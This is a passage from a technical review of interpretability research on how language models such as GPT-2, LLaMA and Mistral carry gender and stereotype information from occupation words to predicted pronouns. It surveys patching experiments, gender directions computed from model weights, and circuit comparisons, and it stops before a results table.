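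Another method does not require choosing a source word. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the stored vectors of every word in a sentence. On average, this narrowed the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" by 0.23 in GPT2-XL and by 0.35 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then restored the original value of one part of the network at a time and measured how much of the gap returned. Restoring MLP layers had the largest effect near the bottom of the network, at the last token of the occupation, while restoring attention had the largest effect near the top, at the last word of the sentence.

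Restoring a single layer had little effect, so Cai and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together. This makes it harder to tell which layers matter, especially in GPT-J, where ten layers are more than a third of the network. In a follow-up experiment directly relevant to step one, they restored the vector at an early layer while holding the MLP layers at their noisy outputs, and the restoration lost its effect. When they restored the vector near the top of the network, holding the MLP layers fixed made little difference. So the early vector could bring back the gender gap only if the MLP layers processed it first.

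Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, found a similar pattern in LLaMA-7B, with noise only on the profession. Restoring MLP outputs at the profession mattered most in layers 0 to 5. These early MLP layers probably don't do anything special for gender, which may be just one of many attributes they add to a word. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave Llama 3.2 1B exam questions and told it to answer as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "good student". Patching the first MLP layer at the one word that differed had nearly the same effect on the answers as patching that layer at every position.

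### Words that span several tokens

GPT-2 treats "nurse" as one token, but the larger models split many occupations into pieces. "Entrepreneur" becomes "entrepr", "ene" and "ur". In their main experiment, Prakash and Lee patched only the last piece, assuming it held the information about the whole word.

The assumption is reasonable because early attention heads can bring information about the first two pieces to "ur", where the MLP layers can respond to the whole word. The model reads from left to right, so the vector at "entrepr" can't contain anything about the pieces that follow. But "entrepr" is distinctive enough to identify the occupation by itself, and a later head can read from it directly. Patching "ur" would then leave a second copy of the gender information untouched.

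Prakash and Lee tested this on sentences where the patch had failed. They paired "entrepreneur" with "librarian", which has the same number of tokens, and patched the MLP outputs at every token of the word, which reversed the pronouns. They don't report how many sentences they retested, so we can't tell how much of the missing quarter this explains. Still, the result means a failed patch at one token is weak evidence that the early MLP layers don't matter.

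### Step two: from the profession to the last word

The second step takes the enriched vector at the profession as input, and its output is what attention heads add at the last position. Attention must play some part, because only attention can move information between positions. An experiment could refute claims about which heads do this, whether they copy gender or the whole word, and whether they copy it directly from the profession.

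Prakash and Lee looked for specific "bias copying" heads. They ranked heads at the positions after the profession using attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate behind edge attribution patching. Patching the top *k* heads, with *k* between 10 and 100, didn't reverse a single sentence in any of the three models. Most heads within a layer had similar scores, so Prakash and Lee inferred that each layer spreads the copying over all its heads. They switched to patching every layer up to layer 20 that contained one of the top 90 heads. This averaged 15 layers in LLaMA-3-8B, or 480 of its 1,024 heads, and 18 layers in the other two models.

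This reversed 80% of sentences in LLaMA-3-8B but fewer than half in Mistral-7B. Raising the limit to layer 25 reversed 83% in Mistral-7B and 85% in LLaMA-2-7B, and including all layers reversed the rest.

The last of these results would hold for any transformer, whether one head copied gender or all 1,024 did. After the profession, the two sentences contain the same words, so any difference at those positions comes from attention. If we replace the output of every attention layer at those positions with its output from the other sentence, everything at the last word becomes identical to the other sentence, including the predicted pronoun.

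Patching 15 layers comes fairly close to that guaranteed result. It shows that, in most sentences, enough gender information has reached the later positions by layer 20 of LLaMA-3-8B to decide the pronoun. In Mistral-7B, much of that information seems to arrive between layers 20 and 25. But the patch replaces everything those layers carry, so it changes heads that copy gender along with heads that copy punctuation. We therefore can't tell from the result which of the 480 heads matter, or whether most of them do.

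Patching the top 100 heads may have failed to reverse the order because they carry little gender information, or because they carry a lot but not quite enough. Prakash and Lee also mention that other heads may compensate for the patched ones. Reporting the change in logit difference for the same patches would help separate the first two explanations.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of copying is spread across more heads in some models than in others. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used passages that give a technician a pronoun, mention a customer with a different one, and then return to the technician. They ranked heads by how much patching them at the last position raised the probability of the technician's pronoun, then ablated the top-ranked heads and measured accuracy on 50 new passages. Ablating 11 heads cut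 accuracy from 94% to 16% in OLMo-2 1B and from 80% to 16% in OLMo-2 7B, while ablating the same number of random heads had little or no effect. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the LLaMA-3-8B that Prakash and Lee studied, accuracy fell only from 100% to 96%, no more than with random heads.

The passages state the pronoun, so a head can copy it without relying on a stereotype. Trinley and colleagues argue that the model uses the same heads for stereotypes, because the parts of the residual stream they associated with stated pronouns overlapped with those they associated with stereotypes. They didn't ablate the heads on sentences in which the stereotype was the only clue to the pronoun.

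Models may also differ in how they use attention and MLP layers. Veloso and Schütze compared the connections shared by all their gender-related tasks. In the middle layers, these connections mostly involved attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B but mostly linked MLPs to each other in Olmo-7B. Connections between MLPs stay at one token position, so Olmo-7B may do more of the processing before or after the transfer.

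### What a head can change: an example with numbers

Suppose a head at "that" puts an attention weight of 0.6 on "nurse". The residual stream at "nurse" has a gender value of 2, where positive numbers mean female, and the other positions have a value of 0. The head's value path has a gain of 1.5, meaning that each unit of gender it copies adds 1.5 to the logit difference. The head then contributes

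$$0.6 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 1.8$$

or nearly all of the +1.98 in the nurse sentence. Now suppose that we replace "nurse" with another occupation, and the head's contribution falls to 0.9. There are at least two ways this could happen:

| | Attention to the occupation | Gender value there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 0.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| The head attends less | 0.3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| The head copies less | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |

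Patching the head's whole output lowers the logit difference by 0.9 in both cases. To tell them apart, we have to patch the attention weights and the content separately. Swapping only the attention weights lowers the head's contribution from 1.8 to 0.9 in the first case but leaves it at 1.8 in the second. Swapping only the content does the reverse.

Often the attention weight and the content both change. Suppose the attention weight falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the gender value falls from 3 to 1.5. The contribution then falls from 1.8 to 0.6, a drop of 1.2. Swapping only the attention weight lowers the contribution by 0.6, and swapping only the content lowers it by 0.9, for a total of 1.5. The separate effects don't add up to the actual drop because the head multiplies attention by content, so it is misleading to attribute a fixed percentage of the change to each.

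Attention weights are never negative, so as long as the occupation has a gender value of 2, changing how much the head attends to it can only change how strongly the head pushes towards "she". For the head to push towards "he", either the value at the occupation has to become negative or the head has to attend to another position with a negative value.

Real networks use both halves. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examines a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. It identifies one group of heads that outputs that name. A second group, in earlier layers, strongly influences the answer by steering the first group's attention away from the repeated name.

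*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) shows a gender association in the attention pattern of one GPT-2 small head. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", the head attends strongly to "nurse" when the next word is "She", and more to "doctor" when it is "He". This example concerns whom a pronoun refers to, so it doesn't show that heads determine which pronoun the model predicts in this way, and nobody intervened on the head.

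Poonia and Jain's experiment suggests that the first two steps can interact. When they replaced the early MLP outputs for a racial identity with those for a word like "good" or "bad", several heads in the middle layers attended much less to that position. If gender works similarly, patching the MLP layers at "nurse" changes both what the later heads copy and how strongly they attend to the word. Prakash and Lee's patches replaced whole MLP or attention outputs, so they can't distinguish these effects.

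### Step three: from the last word to a pronoun

By the third step, the vector at "that" contains gender information from the profession and information about the grammar of the sentence. The output is the difference between the logits for "she" and "he". Attention heads might write this difference directly, in which case the MLP layers at the last word would contribute little to it. If replacing those MLP outputs while keeping the attention outputs fixed hardly changed the logit difference, that would be evidence against the third step.

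To see at which layer the preference appears, Prakash and Lee used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into logits as though it were the network's final output. By layer 20 in LLaMA-3-8B and layer 22 in the other two models, the stereotypical pronoun had the higher logit in more than 70% of sentences. Prakash and Lee proposed that low and middle MLP layers at the last word produce the preference and that higher ones amplify it.

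They tested the higher layers by patching the MLP outputs at the last word from layer 21 upwards. In LLaMA-3-8B, the ranking of the pronouns stayed the same in 93% of sentences. The late MLP layers therefore rarely determine which pronoun ranks higher, but they could still amplify the preference. Suppose the nurse sentence reaches layer 21 with a logit difference of +1.40, and the late MLP layers add 0.58. If we replace their outputs with ones that subtract 0.58, the logit difference ends at +0.82 instead of +1.98, which removes more than half of the preference without reversing it.

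Evidence from other models conflicts on amplification. In GPT2-XL, Cai and colleagues found that some MLP layers near the top, such as layer 35, contributed to the gender gap. In LLaMA-7B, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that MLP layers 18 to 25 at the last position conveyed bias, but that the very last layers weakly counteracted it. The last layers may act differently in different models, or the three methods may be detecting different effects.

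Prakash and Lee's test produced few reversals. In LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they were most common for male professions in "The … cried because" and for female professions in "The … yelled because". Prakash and Lee suspect that the late MLP layers associate the verbs with a gender. If so, part of the pronoun preference comes from the verb, and an account that starts from the profession word will miss it.

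They have more direct evidence for the middle layers, but from a single example. Given "Washing the dishes is the duty of the", LLaMA-3-8B's top predictions are words like "wife", "kitchen" and "maid". Replacing the first MLP layer's output at "dishes" with its output for "road" changed these to words like "residents" and "municipality". Using its output for "car" instead changed them to words like "driver" and "man". This extends step one to a word that isn't an occupation.

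To test the last position, Prakash and Lee dropped the final "the" from the prompt. The model still gave "woman" a high probability, but "wife" became much less likely. When they copied the outputs of MLP layers 4 to 15 from the last word of the full prompt into the shortened one, "wife" returned to the top ten. They conclude that these layers combine "woman" with the grammar of the sentence to produce "wife". That is plausible, but the two prompts end in different words, so the patch also brings in everything else these layers compute at "the". Prakash and Lee report no matching test of the middle MLP layers for pronouns after a profession, so step three has less support than step one.

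### A circuit that passes through the word "is"

In the three-step account, gender information moves from the profession word to the last word, but it could stop at another word on the way. The best-described example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Chris Mathwin, Guillaume Corlouer and colleagues found with ACDC for their weekend hackathon entry, *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* (2023). They used sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he".

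The circuit is about first names, so it concerns factual gender and doesn't involve occupations or stereotypes. It can show how GPT-2 small moves gender information through a sentence, but not whether the model uses the same path for "nurse".

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the paper that introduced ACDC, reruns the search on 100 of these sentences and describes the result. Head 4.3 means head 3 in layer 4, counting from zero:

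1. At the name, head 0.4 and the MLP in layer 0 process the stored vector for "Dave". The MLPs in layers 3 and 5 are also important there.
2. At "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend back to the name and bring in information from it. The MLP in layer 7 then processes the result. It has more incoming connections than any other component in the circuit.
3. At the end of the sentence, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and write the expected pronoun. The MLPs in layers 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the output.

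Mathwin and colleagues checked that the heads attend to these positions when the model runs normally. They also patched individual paths through the network, which gave further evidence that the route through "is" matters.

The circuit has the same components as the three-step account, but the transfer happens twice, with an MLP processing the information in between. A search only for heads that move information directly from the name to the end of the sentence would have missed heads 9.7 and 10.9, which read from "is".

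In "The nurse said that", the verb "said" could play the same role. Cai and colleagues' results partly test this, because they restored the residual stream at each word in turn. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, they report large effects in only two regions, one at the occupation and one at the last word. If all the gender information had passed through a word in between, restoring the vector there should have had a large effect too. So those models probably had no relay, or one that was weak or spread over several words.

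The main weakness of the name circuit is its comparison sentence. Mathwin and colleagues replaced the name with "That person", as in "That person is a really great friend, isn't", which removes the name as well as its gender. One of the hackathon's judges pointed out that part of the circuit probably recognises that a name is present and a pronoun is due, and attends to the name. Only the rest would look up the name's gender. The judge recommended comparing "Dave" with a name of the opposite gender, so that the first part would do the same thing in both sentences and cancel out of the comparison.

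The same judge was surprised by how much the circuit depended on connections that affect where the final heads attend. The choice of comparison could also explain this. A head may attend to "is" more strongly after any name than after "That person", regardless of the name's gender. In the example with numbers, the attention weight would change but the gender value would not. Comparing "Dave" with "Sarah" would show whether the attention weights respond to gender.

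### Neurons that raise "woman" or "man"

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, traced the path in more detail in Llama-7B. They compared two prompts. After "The nurse is a", the model ranks "woman" 15th and "man" 109th among possible next words. After "The guard is a", it ranks "man" 4th and "woman" 189th.

They looked for neurons that ranked highly in both. In this model, a neuron with a negative activation subtracts its fixed vector instead of adding it, so one neuron can push towards either gender. Yu and Ananiadou extend the idea to attention heads. A head compresses what it reads into a short list of numbers before writing to the residual stream, and they call each of these numbers an attention neuron.

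They give four examples of what they call gender neurons:

| Neuron | Words it raises when positive | Activation for "nurse" | Activation for "guard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 11 | "herself", "woman" | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| MLP, layer 14 | "himself", "male" | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Attention, layer 18, head 7 | "himself", "gentleman" | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| MLP, layer 20 | "herself", "mother" | 1.09 | −0.03 |

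All eight activations have the sign that favours the stereotypical answer. In Yu and Ananiadou's account, the first two neurons respond to the occupation, the attention neuron moves this information to the last position, and the fourth neuron responds there.

The attention neuron's activation is negative for "nurse" and positive for "guard". Since attention weights can't be negative, the change of sign at the occupation must come from the content the head reads. So in these two sentences, at least part of the gender information travels through the head's value path.

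The last neuron is much less symmetrical, responding strongly to "nurse" and barely at all to "guard". If the model represented gender as a single number, from female to male, and every later component responded to it in proportion, we would expect the two activations to be closer in size. This neuron does a lot to raise "woman", while the preference for "man" must depend mostly on other components.

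The first two neurons are in layers 11 and 14, whereas Limisiewicz and colleagues found the largest early effects in layers 0 to 5 of the same model. The two methods probably detect different stages of the computation. Yu and Ananiadou used the model's weights to score each of these MLP neurons by how closely its output vector matched what the important attention neurons respond to. This score favours neurons whose output an attention head reads directly. Restoring an early layer also captures all of that layer's later effects, including those on neurons in layers 11 and 14.

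Head 7 in layer 18 also stood out in a separate test on 2,000 sentences about occupations, traits, hobbies and other common words. Yu and Ananiadou ranked heads by how much they directly raised the score of the predicted word and by how much the bias fell when each head was disabled. Only four heads were in the top 20 on both lists. Head 7 in layer 18 had the largest effect when disabled, and a head in layer 29 had the largest direct effect. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the layer 18 head already carries gender information and that later heads strengthen it. Reducing a bias is easier than reversing it, and the two studies used different models and sentences, which may explain why Prakash and Lee could not reverse the bias in any sentence with 100 heads.

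The four neurons come from two sentences, so it is less clear how general they are. Yu and Ananiadou checked for shared neurons by averaging importance scores over 1,000 sentences. The ten neurons with the highest averages were among the 300 most important in more than 60% of individual sentences. Two of the ten have no particular connection with gender, so the overlap overstates how much the sentences share a mechanism for gender.

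These two neurons are among what Yu and Ananiadou call general neurons. They are in layer 2 and respond to the marker that the model places before the first word. When Yu and Ananiadou set both to zero, the model's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic. The marker comes before "nurse" or "guard", so the activations there are identical in both sentences and can't carry information about the occupation. The two neurons scored highly because the method measured how much each neuron helps to produce the predicted word. Patching between the two sentences at that position would have had exactly zero effect.

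## Gender directions computed from the model's weights

In the numerical example, the residual stream at "nurse" had a gender value of 2, and the head added 1.5 to the logit difference for each unit it copied. A real residual stream has no entry labelled "gender", so we also need to know which combination of entries the head responds to. The value path is a matrix stored in the model, so we can calculate this combination from it. Dunefsky and Cohan do this with observable propagation, a method that needs almost no data.

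### Working backwards from "she" minus "he"

The network's last step gives the logit difference as the dot product of the residual stream with $d = u_{\text{she}} - u_{\text{he}}$. Dunefsky and Cohan call any fixed weighted sum of logits like this one an observable. A head's direct contribution to it is the dot product of the head's output with $d$, which we can rearrange:

$$\Big(\sum_{j} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}\Big) \cdot d \;=\; \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,(x_j \cdot g), \qquad g = W_{OV}\, d$$

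On the left, each word's vector goes forwards through the value path. On the right, $d$ goes backwards through it once to give $g$, which is the same for every sentence. The dot product $x_j \cdot g$ is how far the head would push towards "she" if it put all its attention on position *j*.

Take a residual stream with only two entries, where "nurse" is (3, 2), $d$ is (1, −1) and the head's value path is

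$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matrix by $d$ gives $g$ = (0, 1.5). The dot product of $g$ with the vector for "nurse" is 3, and multiplying by the attention weight of 0.6 gives a contribution of 1.8, as in the earlier example. The gender value of 2 in that example is the second entry of the "nurse" vector, and the gain of 1.5 is the head's weight on that entry.

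### Directions that a head reads and directions that are only present

Suppose that "man" is (−3, −2) in the same toy model. Both entries now differ between the two words, so a classifier trained to tell female words from male ones could use either, and might well rely more on the first, where the gap is wider. But only the second entry affects this head's contribution to the choice of pronoun. Changing the second entry of "nurse" from 2 to −2 changes the contribution from 1.8 to −1.8, whereas changing the first from 3 to −3 leaves it at 1.8.

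A classifier finds directions along which words differ, while observable propagation finds directions along which a difference would change the output, whether or not real words differ there. For example, if every word had a zero in the second entry, $g$ would still be (0, 1.5), but the head would add nothing. To explain the nurse sentence, we need a direction along which words differ and the difference changes the output.

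*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes a case where the models' internal representations of gender differed from their answers. It studied models that take images as well as text, using pictures in which the person's gender was unclear. For a florist, a nurse or a preschool teacher, the internal representation leaned female, yet some or most of the models answered "male" when they had to choose. A classifier trained on those representations would have mispredicted these answers.

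### Chains of heads and MLP layers

Heads often act through other heads, as in the name circuit that passes through "is". If one head's output goes into a second head, we pass $d$ back through the second value path and then through the first:

$$g = W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_{OV}^{(2)}\, d$$

The contribution along this path is $x \cdot g$ multiplied by both attention weights. Longer chains add one matrix and one attention weight for each additional head.

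The rescaling step before each layer complicates this, because it divides by the length of the residual stream vector, which varies between inputs. It mainly changes the length of $g$, though. For the vectors they compared with trained classifiers, Dunefsky and Cohan found that including the rescaling changed the direction very little, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998 or higher between the two versions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

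MLP layers are harder because they aren't linear. Let $f(x)$ be the dot product of an MLP's output with the vector that the rest of the path reads. Dunefsky and Cohan replace $f$ with a straight-line approximation around some input $x_0$:

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + (x - x_0) \cdot \nabla f(x_0)$$

The gradient, $\nabla f(x_0)$, then replaces $g$. As in edge attribution patching, the gradient can be misleading where the response is flat, so the choice of $x_0$ matters. Dunefsky and Cohan take one input for which $f$ is negative, such as a male name, and one for which it is positive, and search the line between them for a point where $f$ is zero. The gradient there is more likely to describe what separates the two cases, but it is only an approximation for inputs further away.

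### Vector length and the importance of heads

Dunefsky and Cohan tested the method on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a 2021 EleutherAI model with 24 layers of 16 heads each and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Their prompts resemble those for the name circuit.

If we know nothing about a head's inputs, a longer $g$ should mean a larger contribution. To check this, they compared the length of each head's vector with its effect under path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what travels along a chosen path. These are the four longest vectors for "she" minus "he":

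| Head | Length of vector | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 18.11 | 237.3 | below 0.59 |
| 17.14 | 236.2 | 5.00 |
| 13.11 | 186.4 | 3.05 |
| 15.13 | 145.4 | 1.20 |

Three of the four were also the three most important heads under path patching, out of 384. The same was true for "her" minus "him". The exception, head 18.11, has the longest vector for "she" minus "he" but little effect. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that its attention pattern may explain this. A head that rarely attends to the name can copy little from it, however strongly its value path would respond. Another possibility is that the vectors at the positions it attends to barely vary along its direction.

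The vectors also make numerical predictions. Each head has one vector for "she" minus "he", $g_1$, and another for "her" minus "him", $g_2$. Dunefsky and Cohan define a coupling coefficient,

$$C = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}$$

which estimates how much the second dot product rises when the first rises by one. For heads 17.14, 15.13 and 13.11 the weights gave 0.71, 0.80 and 0.75. The slopes measured on about a million tokens of text were 0.77, 0.80 and 0.76, so the estimates were good ones.

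### From names to occupations

Dunefsky and Cohan then looked at stereotypes, using prompts such as "My friend [name] is an excellent". Their second observable adds the logits for "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and subtracts those for "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". Using path patching on one pair of prompts, they identified paths that run from the name through head 6.6 and then head 9.1. Some of these paths pass through the layer 1 MLP before reaching head 6.6.

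The occupation vector had a cosine similarity with the pronoun vector of 0.966 for the paths that start at head 6.6 and 0.977 for those that start at the MLP. For two random vectors with 2,048 entries, the similarity would typically be about 0.02 above or below zero. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model uses the same features to predict pronouns and occupations from a name.

Random vectors are too easy a comparison, however, because the vectors for both tasks went back through the same two heads. Each head in this model compresses the 2,048 entries to 128 before writing its output. If heads 6.6 and 9.1 together pass on little except one direction, almost any pair of output words will give nearly that direction or its opposite. The two tasks would still share that direction, but the high similarity would be weak evidence that it is specific to gender. Passing an unrelated pair such as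 "Democrat" and "Republican" back through the same heads would test this, but the paper doesn't report that test.

Separate evidence links the direction to gender. Among a million tokens of text, those with the highest dot products with the occupation vector were mostly female names or their endings, such as "Catherine", "Mary" and the "abeth" of "Elisabeth". Those with the lowest were mostly male common nouns, such as "husband", "brother" and "son". The difference between names and common nouns suggests that the vector also reflects something other than gender, perhaps whether the word is a name.

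The occupation vector also predicted the model's output. On 600 prompts made from 200 names, its dot product with the activation at the name accounted for 88% of the variance in the occupation score. That figure is high partly because of the choice of names. The score averaged 5.01 for female names and −2.95 for male ones, so any measurement that separates the two groups would account for much of the variance.

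In a similar comparison for pronouns, the vector computed from the weights predicted the pronoun with an r² of 0.945. A direction fitted by regression to activations from 60 prompts did equally well, and the difference between the average female and male activations reached 0.899. Prediction alone is therefore not enough to show what the model uses, and only the derivation from the weights ties a direction to particular heads.

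### How close this comes to an algorithm

A ranked list would say that heads 6.6, 9.1 and 13.11 matter for the pronoun. Observable propagation gives a procedure for one path through them:

1. Take the dot product of the name's vector, at the input to layer 6, with $g$.
2. Multiply it by the attention weights of the three heads.
3. Add the result to the logit difference between "she" and "he".

This procedure specifies a variable, where the model stores it, and an operation on it. It also predicts the path's contribution for untested names. If we change a name's vector along $g$ and the output doesn't change as predicted, either the procedure is wrong or something else in the network compensates.

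However, the second step takes the attention weights as given, so the procedure cannot explain why a head might attend more to female names than to male ones. Dunefsky and Cohan argue that attention patterns move information around, while the value paths perform computation on it. That is reasonable for a head that always attends to the name, but the method would miss the heads in GPT-2 small that steer other heads' attention.

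The choice of paths is another weak point, since the occupation paths came from a single pair of prompts and other sentences may rely on different paths. The task also starts with a name, whose gender counts as factual here, and ends with a stereotyped occupation, whereas the nurse sentence starts with the occupation and ends with a pronoun. We could take the dot product of the pronoun vector with "nurse" and "engineer", but all of Dunefsky and Cohan's test prompts start from names, so their results don't show that an occupation's stereotype lies along the same direction.

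### Adding the vector to male names

In an appendix, Dunefsky and Cohan intervened on the direction itself. They paired each male-name prompt with a female-name prompt and measured how far apart the two names were along the occupation vector for head 6.6. Just before layer 6, they moved the male name's vector that distance along the direction, which gave it the female name's value there and left everything else unchanged. They also tried doubling the distance, both on these prompts and on the pronoun prompts.

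| Prompt | Occupation score | "She" minus "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Female name | 5.01 | 5.04 |
| Male name | −2.95 | −5.14 |
| Male name, distance added once | −0.55 | not reported |
| Male name, distance added twice | 4.88 | 4.88 |

If the output depended linearly on this direction alone, adding the distance once would have raised the score to 5.01. It actually raised the score by only 2.40 of the 7.96 points needed, or about 30%. Doubling the distance covered 98%, more than three times as much, so the response is far from linear. Doubling also overshoots the female name's own value, so it tests the model's response to an exaggerated signal rather than to an ordinary name.

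The direction clearly affects the occupation score, but matching it accounts for less than a third of the difference between male and female names. Some of the rest could come from how later layers respond to a small change, and some from gender information in other directions, which the swap left at its male value.

Dunefsky and Cohan present the experiment as a form of debiasing, though at double strength it gives men the female stereotype instead of removing stereotypes. They also show that, as a side effect, the same change makes the model favour "she" after male names about as strongly as after female ones. They expect similar trade-offs wherever a model uses the same features for wanted and unwanted outputs.

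### One gender direction or several

If gender occupied one direction, an algorithm could represent it with a single variable. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a direction in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", over thousands of Wikipedia sentences, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the pairs differ most. This direction accounted for 32 to 42% of the variance, much more than the second direction in most of the models. The rest of the variance isn't necessarily due to gender, since "she" and "he" can also differ from other pairs in grammar and frequency.

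They then tested how well the first direction alone identifies the gender associated with 470 first names. In Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier given only a name's position along this direction was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for one given the whole vector. In OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier given only the position did better. This doesn't rule out useful gender information in other directions, because a classifier trained on about 330 names with thousands of entries each can easily fit noise.

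In Mistral-7B, by contrast, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 67.8%. An and colleagues note that two components seem to describe gender better than one in this model. They tested the average of the two, but it did little better than chance. Averaging is a poor test because each component's sign is arbitrary, so the two can cancel. A classifier given both components separately would have shown whether the second adds information about gender.

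Position along this direction was only a partial guide to behaviour. An and colleagues had the models predict occupations from biographies with different first names inserted. For each of 28 occupations, they measured how much accuracy depended on the name's gender, and how closely the predicted probability followed the name's position along the gender direction. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. But the second measure missed a bias for "nurse" and suggested one for "physician" that the model's answers didn't show. The gender direction comes from differences between words, so it may not be the direction that later layers use to predict an occupation.

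Removing a direction is a more direct test. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) assumed a single gender direction in each of eight models and asked the models to state the gender in a sentence. They estimated the direction from the activations, weighting each sentence by how strongly the model favoured one gender. They then removed it at one late layer and measured the remaining gap between the probabilities of female and male words. The gap fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B and from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. One direction seems to be nearly enough for this task in Mistral-Nemo-12B. About half of the gap remains in the other two models because of other directions or what later layers add.

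A direction's zero point may shift on a new task even when the direction itself carries over. Cyberey and colleagues applied the direction from Qwen-1.8B to sentences with a missing pronoun, and positions along it still correlated at 0.82 with the model's pronoun preference. But most sentences fell on the female side, including many where the model preferred "he". Subtracting the average activation for the new task largely fixed this. An algorithm that treats positive values as female and negative ones as male could therefore fail on a new kind of sentence, even with the right direction.

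Other methods give much higher counts. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) looked for every dimension in the MLP outputs of Llama 2 13B that correlates with stereotypical gender, and found between about 300 and 800 in each of 12 layers. Stereotypical gender was spread over many dimensions with weak correlations, while factual gender was concentrated in a few with strong ones. Some of the weak correlations may be sampling noise, because the estimate came from 219 professions in 11 sentence templates. The count also includes every dimension where gender is present, though later layers may use only a few of them.

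*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) fits a gender direction in a Dutch version of BERT, an older type of language model, and also trains a separate classifier on each of the 768 entries in the model's vectors. Gender could be detectable in hundreds of entries and still lie along one direction, because a direction usually has a non-zero value in every entry.

Gender may not be encoded entirely linearly either. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tested GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors that predates transformers. It applied LEACE, which removes all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could use. LEACE removed only two of the 300 dimensions, and a nonlinear classifier could still identify gender with 96% accuracy. GloVe isn't a language model, but a transformer's MLP layers can also respond to nonlinear patterns, so counting gender directions could miss information that the model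 uses.

A model may also represent gender information from different sources in separate directions. Trinley and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions by testing how swapping their values between sentences changes the model's output. The directions for repeating the most recent pronoun were largely separate from those for stereotypes. In Gemma-2-9B, on sentences designed to isolate the effect of the most recent pronoun, swapping values along the pronoun directions produced the expected pronoun in 99% of cases, compared with 14% for the stereotype directions. The separation was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the corresponding figures were 68% and 59%.

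These counts don't contradict one another because they measure different things. The count that matters for an algorithm is how many directions the later heads and MLP layers read when the model predicts "she" or "he". Observable propagation could measure this for the value paths of a given model, by computing a vector for every important path and counting how many point in clearly different directions. Dunefsky and Cohan mostly compared vectors for different tasks within the same head or path, so their results don't settle whether different heads read the same direction.

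## Whether stereotypes and factual gender share one mechanism

A model favours "she" after both "woman" and "nurse", although only "woman" is female by definition. Early layers could write a single gender value at either word, which later layers read regardless of whether it came from a definition or a stereotype. Or the network could keep two values, one for factual gender and one for stereotypes, each of which raises the score of "she". Even then, the two values would have to be combined somewhere, because both change the logit difference between "she" and "he", so we need to find out how early that happens.

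Whether stereotypes and factual gender share one mechanism affects what debiasing can achieve. If "woman" and "nurse" share one gender value from the start, erasing it removes the stereotype but also the information the model uses to choose the pronoun after "The woman said that". Removing only the stereotype would then require changing what the early layers write at "nurse". If there are two values, erasing the stereotypical one at any point before the model combines them would leave pronoun agreement intact.

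Dunefsky and Cohan's pronoun and occupation vectors have high cosine similarities, which hints at a shared mechanism, but their prompts all started from names. Later studies compare stereotypical and factual words directly and reach different conclusions.

### How GKnow is built

Veloso and Schütze built the GKnow benchmark for this comparison. Each prompt pairs a subject and an answer from two different groups of gendered terms. There are five groups: pronouns, explicit gender words such as "woman", first names, nouns such as "sister", and stereotypical terms such as "nurse" or "nurturing person". This makes 20 kinds of prompt. A prompt counts as stereotypical if either its subject or its answer is a stereotypical term.

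The full benchmark has 91,490 prompts, of which Veloso and Schütze used 6,992. For their main analysis they kept the eight tasks where the answer is a pronoun ("The nurse is nice, isn't") or a statement of gender ("The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:"). On the other tasks, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B gave the expected answers average probabilities below 0.3%.

They ranked the edges for each task with EAP-IG, a form of edge attribution patching that averages gradients, here over five points. They then added edges to the circuit from the highest score down, 10,000 at a time, until its faithfulness reached 80%. Faithfulness is the share of the model's original behaviour that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. In these models, 10,000 edges are less than 1% of the total and 100,000 are less than 7%.

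### Circuits that work on each other's tasks

To compare the circuits, Veloso and Schütze ran each one on the prompts of the other tasks. If factual and stereotypical gender used entirely different edges, a circuit for one should fail on the other. These are the results for pronoun answers in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means full recovery:

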